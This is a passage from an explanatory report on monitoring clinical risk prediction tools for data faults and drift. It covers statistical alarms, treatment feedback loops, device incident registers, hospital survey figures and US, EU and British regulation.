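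The best monitor for predicting harm depended on the kind of harm. The average shift in the predicted probabilities best predicted a worse Brier score, with less than half the error of a simple guess. For loss of AUROC, it was less accurate than the guess, and monitoring the internal representation worked better. Both classifiers were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the team's minimum of 0.75, but the main result held in two other classifiers that scored above 0.76. The changes were artificial, so the 97% is not an estimate of how often a hospital would get an alarm.

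Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a monitor of this kind on ordinary hospital records. They used 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks from 91 inputs. The monitor examined the model's outputs in a moving window of 14 days and needed no outcomes. The results were mixed:

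- Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, and the monitor found no shift.
- One hospital changed how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests it ordered, and the monitor detected both changes. After them, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower.
- Over the pandemic as a whole it found no shift, but the moving window picked out April 2020.

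The troponin result could mean that the new test did not affect the predictions, or that the monitor missed an effect. Because the monitor tracked only outputs, it would not raise an alert in the first case even if every troponin value had changed. A count of results by test type would have shown the switch, but not whether it affected the predictions.

Pooling data from several hospitals can hide a fault at one of them. If a broken mapping loses half the diabetes codes at one of ten equal sites, the overall share of patients with a code falls only from 10% to 9.5%. In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) simulated several centres and gave each its own monitor. Every version of this design beat a central monitor, by 1.4% to 10.3% on the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share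 of real changes caught. The best version for sites without their own reference data had an F1 score of only 74.3%.

### Tracking outcomes

The most direct check compares the scores with what happened to the patients. It covers every kind of fault, including false values that look normal, but it is slow and needs many patients. For the hidden-diabetes example, the table shows each change divided by its standard error, which is the variation expected from chance alone. A value of 2 is the usual minimum for an alarm.

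| Measure | Correct data | Fault | Size of change, 1,000 patients | Size of change, 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a diabetes code | 10% | 5% | 5.3 | 17 |
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

A ratio of 1.12 would raise an alarm about five times in six with 10,000 patients, but about one time in six with 1,000. AUROC looks better than the O/E ratio here only because diabetes is the model's sole input. In a tool with a dozen inputs, AUROC would barely change.

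Outcome tracking is also slow, because QRISK2 predicts risk over ten years. A practice could check its scores after one year, but if events occur at an even rate, it would have seen only a tenth of them. Following 10,000 patients for one year would then be no more informative than following 1,000 for ten. Detecting the fault after one year would take about 100,000 patients, which is realistic for a software supplier that pools data from its practices but not for a single practice.

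A control chart uses the evidence better by adding up small differences over time. In a CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum), each month's result changes a running total:

new total = old total + (observed − expected) / s − 0.5

Here s is the usual chance variation in a month's count. If the total falls below 0, it restarts at 0, and if it passes 5, the chart raises an alarm. Subtracting 0.5 each month keeps the total near 0 while the tool is accurate. Suppose 1,000 new patients a month have the hidden-diabetes fault and their outcomes are known quickly. The excess is about seven events a month, roughly equal to s, so the total climbs by almost half a point a month and passes 5 after about 11 months on average. Without a fault, this chart would give a false alarm about once in 80 years.

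Such charts are well established for judging doctors and hospitals. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) mentions a related method that researchers applied retrospectively to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them. A risk-adjusted chart calculates the expected number of events from the patients' predicted risks, so a month with sicker patients does not by itself raise an alarm.

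Outcomes can drift as well. When Cabanillas Silva and colleagues replayed their models at two German hospitals, calibration changed for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The hospitals had recorded sepsis and delirium with discharge codes, whereas kidney injury was calculated from laboratory results. The researchers suspect that coding habits had shifted, though they did not test this. A smaller sample or a lower event rate did not produce the same drift in the kidney model, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

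### When treatment changes the outcomes

A tool that works changes the outcomes it predicts. If doctors treat the patients it flags, some of the predicted events never happen, and the tool seems to overstate risk. In the diabetes example, the effect on the O/E ratio depends on how many events treatment prevents among flagged patients:

| Events prevented by treatment | O/E ratio, correct data | O/E ratio, half of diabetes hidden |
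|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| A quarter | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Half | 0.85 | 1.04 |

In the last row, the working tool looks badly calibrated and the faulty one looks fine. A hospital that recalibrated the working tool to these figures would lower everyone's score, and some patients would lose a treatment that was protecting them.

Treatment also flattens the calibration slope, because it prevents events among the patients with the highest scores. That may explain part of Kopanitsa's results. The slope fell most for the deterioration and sepsis tools, which prompt staff to act, and least for the two that do not send alerts.

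One solution is to monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, showed that this is valid if doctors decide whom to treat using only the score and other recorded facts. It is also valid if doctors use something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays the same over time. The untreated patients may then be healthier than their scores suggest, but monitoring can still detect new changes.

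The method suits the hidden-diabetes fault because the 500 patients the tool misses are among the untreated. The fault raises the O/E ratio in untreated patients from 1.00 to 1.15, however well the treatment works. The method would miss a fault that wrongly flags healthy people, as happened with gestational diabetes in QCovid, if doctors treated everyone flagged.

Doctors' trust in the tool can hide its errors from monitoring in a similar way. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. This greatly delayed the alarm when the tool went wrong mainly for high-risk patients, because almost none of them remained untreated. Trust made little difference when the tool went wrong equally for high-risk and low-risk patients.

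Another test replayed the method on 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an anaesthetic and was frozen in 2019. The chart began to rise in May 2020 but raised its alarm only in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and patients had been exposed to the virus. The alarm did not show which of these mattered, so staff would have had to find the cause.

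A later paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compared monitoring designs for a tool that predicts whether a patient will have to return to hospital. In the simulation, doctors could book a follow-up visit for high-risk patients. The tool became less accurate after patient 500, and the team varied how this happened across 12 settings.

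A simple chart of predictive values, with no correction for treatment, was the fastest design to raise an alarm when the whole population changed, but among the slowest in other settings. It was fast partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors began to use the tool. The most reliable design checked whether the predictions had become too extreme in any group of patients. However, its statistic is harder to explain to a doctor, and an alarm may only mean that the tool had never been well calibrated in some small group.

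Choosing at random which patients get a follow-up visit prevents the distortion. In the 2023 simulations, this sped up detection when the change affected patients who had a follow-up visit, but slowed it when the change affected those who did not. Random choice also means withholding care that the tool recommends, so it is acceptable only where doctors are unsure whether that care helps.

### False alarms

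A test with the usual 5% limit gives a false alarm one time in 20 when the data have not changed. A hospital that checks 50 inputs every week would get about 130 false alarms a year. For the Michigan *C. difficile* model, with 8,070 inputs checked every day, there would be about 400 a day. Stricter limits cause fewer false alarms but delay the detection of real changes. A sensible compromise is to check only the inputs that most influence the model's predictions, and to raise an alarm only when a change lasts for several days.

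The monitors that Badea's team tested raised false alarms in 6 of 120 windows of unchanged images, the 5% rate they were designed for. Feng's 2022 charts were set to have a 10% chance of raising any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. In simulations they kept to this rate for a fixed model given enough initial data, but one kind of model that kept retraining set off alarms in 19% to 24% of runs. Some of these alarms were not false, because the model was not perfectly calibrated after each update.

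Very little is known about how many alarms staff get in practice or how they respond. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that most studies test one aspect of monitoring, and that only a few recent reports describe a system in operation. Every alarm needs someone to investigate it, and TPP's warning about alert fatigue at data entry applies here too.

### Recalibrating, retraining or switching off

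Recalibration adjusts the scores by a formula but keeps the patients in the same order, or nearly so. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest recalibrating when predicted and observed risks no longer match, and retraining when the tool's ranking of patients or its usefulness has got worse. This advice is reasonable when the patients or their care have changed, but bad when the data feed is broken.

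If a hospital recalibrates the faulty diabetes tool until the O/E ratio is 1 again, the score of the 500 hidden patients rises from 4.7% to about 5.3%, still far below the 10% threshold, even though the alarm has stopped. Retraining on the faulty records raises the score only to 5.5%. The feed should therefore be the first thing to check after any alarm, and counting the codes would show within minutes whether it is faulty.

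When the data feed is sound, retraining can help. Subasri and colleagues found that updating the model when the monitor raised an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. Using the latest 60 days of data worked best, as longer periods made the model forget older patterns or fit chance ones. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. The direction of that result is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe because even a model no better than guessing (0.5) would have had to reach 0.94.

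Retraining also interferes with monitoring. In a simulation with a large change, Feng's 2022 study found that continual retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. With a small change, the chart raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs, often because the model had already adapted. Adapting is good if the world has changed, but bad if the change is a data fault. The study also shows that a hospital must use different patients for retraining and monitoring. The San Francisco replay used 40% of patients for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Retraining every ten patients raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.63, which is still poor.

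All these repairs need outcomes. The adjustment for unreliable codes that the Massachusetts General Hospital group proposes needs them only once, to set its strength. It gives each patient's codes a score from 0 to 1 and multiplies the predicted risk by

1 + α × (patient's score − average score) / average score

With α at 2.5, the value chosen for dementia, the adjustment halves the predicted risk of a patient whose codes score 20% below average. In 3,550 simulated datasets, it improved results for all six conditions tested, while isotonic regression, a standard method, lowered AUROC to between 0.51 and 0.56. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of patients, so it probably gave most of them the same score.

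Using the formula to handle the faults in QRISK2 would be risky because it lowers the estimated risk for patients with sparse or vague records, including people whose diagnoses the tool has missed. Someone whose diabetes was missed could become even less likely to be offered treatment. A warning that the record is incomplete would be safer.

Switching the tool off stops the correct scores as well as the wrong ones. The faulty diabetes tool still flags 500 patients correctly, and if treatment prevents a quarter of their events, turning the tool off with nothing in its place would lead to about 23 events that treatment would have prevented. The case for switching off is stronger if doctors take a low score as a reason not to look further, or if the fault leads to treatment that harms healthy people. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, which deals with AI systems that check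 the output of other AI systems, advises verifying the fallback before disabling anything that acts as a safeguard. The fallback for QRISK2 was an online calculator. For a sepsis tool, the fallback is a nurse or doctor who notices that a patient is getting worse, and a hospital that has come to rely on alerts should find out whether its staff still notice without them.

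## Incident registers, hospital surveys and rules on monitoring

No one keeps a count of data failures in clinical risk tools. The closest substitutes are registers of medical device incidents and surveys in which hospitals describe their own checks.

### Reports on devices that use machine learning

American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries involving their medical devices, and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

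*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, most of them filed by manufacturers between 2015 and 2021. In 218 events (82%) the problem was in the data going into the device, in 28 (11%) it was inside the device, usually in the algorithm, and in 18 (7%) it was in how people used the device.

The 82% is weak evidence about bad data, since the device captured no data in 203 of the 218 events. Mechanical faults, such as a scan that stopped halfway, caused most of these failures, and a single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 15 of the 266 events (6%) involved data captured with errors, such as images with a part cut off. Few events harmed patients, but harm was much more common in problems of use (10 of 18) than in problems with the device (33 of 248).

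Two of the harmful events resemble faults in risk tools. In one, radiotherapy software contained a calibration curve defined in the wrong terms, and seven patients received too much radiation. In the other, someone entered wrong data for a breast biopsy, so the markers went into the wrong place and surgeons had to remove them. But four fifths of the events involved devices that use images, and none of the device types was a risk score based on health record data.

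Later analyses cover more devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events, including one death, for 36 of 691 devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices. About 63% of the reports concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but its breakdown gives about 82% for the four largest product types.

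As Babic and colleagues point out, the makers of these products may report more carefully, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how often people use each device. The concentration of reports therefore does not show that the products are dangerous. None of the reports gives the location of the event, 32% give no date, and 73% leave out whether the reporter was a health professional. Without a location, an investigator cannot tell whether ten reports describe one hospital's broken data feed or a fault in the product everywhere.

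### Why data faults seldom become reports

Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when 30 of them have it. The device is badly miscalibrated, but no single patient's result is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% risk has a 20% chance of being healthy. The reporting system takes in individual events, and the miscalibration produces no single event to report. The same holds for the hidden-diabetes fault.

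Staff can also fail to report problems they do see. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons. Staff may not connect the harm with the device, may not know where to report it, or may work where reporting is not customary. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it, and no rule requires them to tell anyone.

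Recalls give a rough idea of how much the reports miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found no reports or notices for 826 of them, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. Either the problems with these 22 devices came to light in some other way, or the search, which relied on product and company names, missed the reports.

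The study also sorted problems into standard categories. Twenty categories came up often enough to analyse, including temperature and contamination, but none of them covers wrong or missing input data. A data fault would have to go under a category such as software or output, where a researcher would struggle to find it.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined recalls in a slightly larger group of devices. According to MedTech Dive, it found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A measurement error can start in the data or in the algorithm, so these figures do not show how many recalls were due to data.

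Even a complete register would be a poor measure of harm, because it counts events rather than patients. The mapping fault in SystmOne, which led to a review of about 260,000 patients, could appear as a single report. *From model failure to system harm* concludes that such reports give no reliable estimate of how often harm occurs. The small number of recorded data failures is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

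### Risk tools outside the device rules

All of these analyses start from devices that the FDA has authorised, so they leave out failures in models that hospitals built for themselves or that records suppliers never submitted for authorisation.

American law also excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous glucose trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it, and it must let the professional review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

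FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, applies these criteria to examples. Several are close to tools discussed above:

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Warnings about drug interactions and allergies | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis |
| Risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
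| The same calculation for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Alert for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Alert for deterioration based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device |

The second row is new. According to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the 2022 guidance denied the exemption to any software that produced a risk score, and the FDA has now removed that wording. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made the change without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for a revision of this size.

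The FDA treats urgent tools more strictly because a doctor with minutes to act has no time to check the software and tends to follow it. That is a good reason to regulate sepsis alerts but a weaker one to leave long-term scores alone, because having time to check does not help a doctor who cannot see that anything is wrong. The QRISK2 fault lasted about seven years even though doctors used the tool without any hurry. Britain's device regulator dealt with it, but under the 2026 guidance the FDA might never hear of a similar fault in an American calculator.

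### What hospitals say they check

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their software every year. The federal health IT office, which pays for the survey, published the 2024 results in a paper by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In that year, 71% of hospitals used predictive tools within their records system, up from 66% in 2023. The term covers older statistical scores as well as machine learning. These are the shares of user hospitals that had evaluated their tools on data from their own hospital or group:

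| Type of check | All or most tools | Some or few tools | Any tools | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 79% | 18% |

Healthcare Dive reports much lower figures from Nong and colleagues' study of the 2023 survey, with 61% of user hospitals testing accuracy on local data and 44% testing for bias. The difference between 61% and 82% does not show progress, because Chang and colleagues give 80% for 2023 on the same basis as the 82%. Their 2023 figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their tools are 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, so Nong's team was probably counting only those hospitals. Hospitals did become more thorough, as the share that checked the accuracy of all or most tools rose from 63% to 71%.

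Of the 71% of American hospitals that use predictive tools, 58% monitor all or most of them after launch, which is roughly 41% of all hospitals. The other users, about 30% of all hospitals, monitor fewer, monitor none or do not know.

### What a "yes" means

Hospitals were asked what share of their models had been evaluated using data from the hospital or its wider group. A hospital could truthfully answer "all" if someone at another hospital in the group had tested each model once, several years earlier. For monitoring after launch, a single look at the results counts the same as a daily check.

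The question also does not mention input data. A practice that had compared the QRISK2 formula with patients' outcomes in a research database would have evaluated its accuracy without checking the code mapping in SystmOne. Evaluating "some" tools may also leave out the ones that matter most to patients, since the 82% includes any hospital that tests only its billing model. Among user hospitals, 61% apply predictive tools to billing and 67% to scheduling.

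Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey. The office adjusted the results for size, ownership and region, but could not adjust for the possibility that careful hospitals were more likely to respond. One person, usually the chief information officer, answered for the whole hospital. Nearly one in five respondents could not tell whether anyone monitored the tools after launch, which is worrying because a nurse who received a strange alert would have trouble finding out whom to call.

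Three quarters of the hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluation. They named committees for predictive tools most often (66%) and IT staff least often (41%). Yet IT staff usually maintain the interfaces and code tables where many data faults begin. A committee that sees only a quarterly AUROC would probably miss these faults.

### The gap between hospitals

The averages hide large differences. The figures for checks in this table appear to count hospitals that evaluate all or most of their tools:

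| Hospital | Uses predictive tools | Checks accuracy | Monitors after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 38% |
| Customer of the largest records supplier | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| Customer of another supplier | 50% | 52% | 49% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 53% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those in groups and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Belonging to a group may not explain the difference, since hospitals in groups also tend to be larger and richer.

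Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports, citing Nong's study, that hospitals with higher profit margins and those that had built their own models were more likely to test models locally. Hospitals that can build a model already employ people who can test one. Most hospitals depend on others for at least some of their tools, and 80% of hospitals that use these tools have one from their records supplier.

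According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that a hospital might not test for reasons including cost, a shortage of technical staff, no financial reward, and a belief that nobody requires it. The belief that nobody requires testing is largely correct.

Hospitals also have more to monitor. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their records system in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. When these programs draft notes, they change the data that the risk tools read.

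### American rules

The FDA's non-binding guidance on decision support recommends that developers list the inputs a product needs, how staff should obtain them and what quality they must have. It also recommends that the output alert the doctor to missing, corrupted or unexpected values. A note that a score rested on an assumed BMI, or on one recorded 17 years earlier at age 11, would have been useful in the vaccination programme. But the advice would not have exposed the QRISK2 fault, because software cannot detect the absence of a code it was never programmed to recognise.

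For products that do count as devices, the FDA lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing future changes to a model and the tests each change must pass. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This helps a company that retrains its model, but it does not cover a hospital that replaces its laboratory system and so changes the model's inputs. In September 2025 the FDA requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and how to respond when it falls, but the request created no duty. The agency's commissioner, Martin Makary, said in January 2026 that it was working on a new framework for AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026).

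The federal health IT office certifies records software under a separate set of rules, and its HTI-1 rule covers predictive tools inside that software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a developer who includes such a tool must give users enough technical information to judge whether it is valid, fair and safe. Hospitals often call the document containing this information a model card. The rule defines a predictive tool as one that learns relationships from training data, which excludes hand-written rules like the one that probably selected Alexander Reid.

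ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria, revise seven and "fully remove" the model card requirement (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The change would apply from the date the final rule takes effect (ONC, *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*). The requirement was still in force in February 2026, when the California Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to ONC about the plan and compared the model card to a nutrition label.

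According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the reason given for removing the cards is that nobody has demonstrated their clinical usefulness. This describes the evidence fairly, but the office had introduced the rule only about two years earlier, so there had been little time to gather any. Although a card cannot reveal a broken data feed, it can describe the inputs the developers used and the patients in their data, and without this information a hospital has nothing to compare its own data with.

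In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued voluntary guidance. They asked hospitals to monitor AI tools after launch and to report safety problems confidentially, so that others can learn from them.

### European and British rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the most explicit duties on data. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. That would rule out the stroke dataset on Kaggle, whose source can't be traced. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 26 makes the user, such as a hospital,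 responsible for the relevance of any input data it controls, which American rules mostly don't cover. The Act was originally due to apply to these devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require device manufacturers to collect information on their products in use and to report serious incidents. In the English health service, safety standards also require software suppliers (DCB0129) and the organisations that install their software (DCB0160) to keep a log of hazards. QCovid's hazard log listed poor coding, but the national run still misread gestational diabetes.

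### Who should do the monitoring

The argument for local checks is that a tool's performance and input data vary between hospitals. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.54 at one hospital in a network and 0.72 at another, so a national average would have misled both. Each hospital also maps its own records to a tool's inputs, and only its staff know about local changes such as new laboratory equipment.

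Most hospitals are too small to learn much from outcomes, but a supplier can pool data from hundreds of sites and correct a shared fault once for all of them. The error in SystmOne affected about 2,600 practices, and asking each of them to test the same code table would have made no sense.

Central monitoring can miss a fault at a single site because the figures are pooled, and suppliers have a commercial interest in favourable results. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every quarter on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which a device operates. They concede that the data can change without the manufacturer's knowledge, as happens when a hospital alters its feed. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* proposes a system modelled on drug safety, where regulators watch for side effects in large populations after approval.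 However, unlike a drug, which is chemically the same in every hospital, a risk tool in effect becomes a different product when its code mapping changes.

It therefore makes sense to divide the work by who controls each part. The supplier can test the formula and any code table it ships to all its customers, and the hospital can check what its own systems send. This would still leave small independent hospitals, which have the least money and the fewest specialists, responsible for their own feeds.

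These hospitals could run input checks, such as counting how many patients have each diagnosis code, if someone else wrote the software. They would need to know what share of patients to expect with each code, and a staff member would need time to investigate when the figure changed, but they would not have to wait for outcomes or employ a statistician. Suppliers could build the counts into the records software and provide the expected figures, but none of the American rules described here requires them to.
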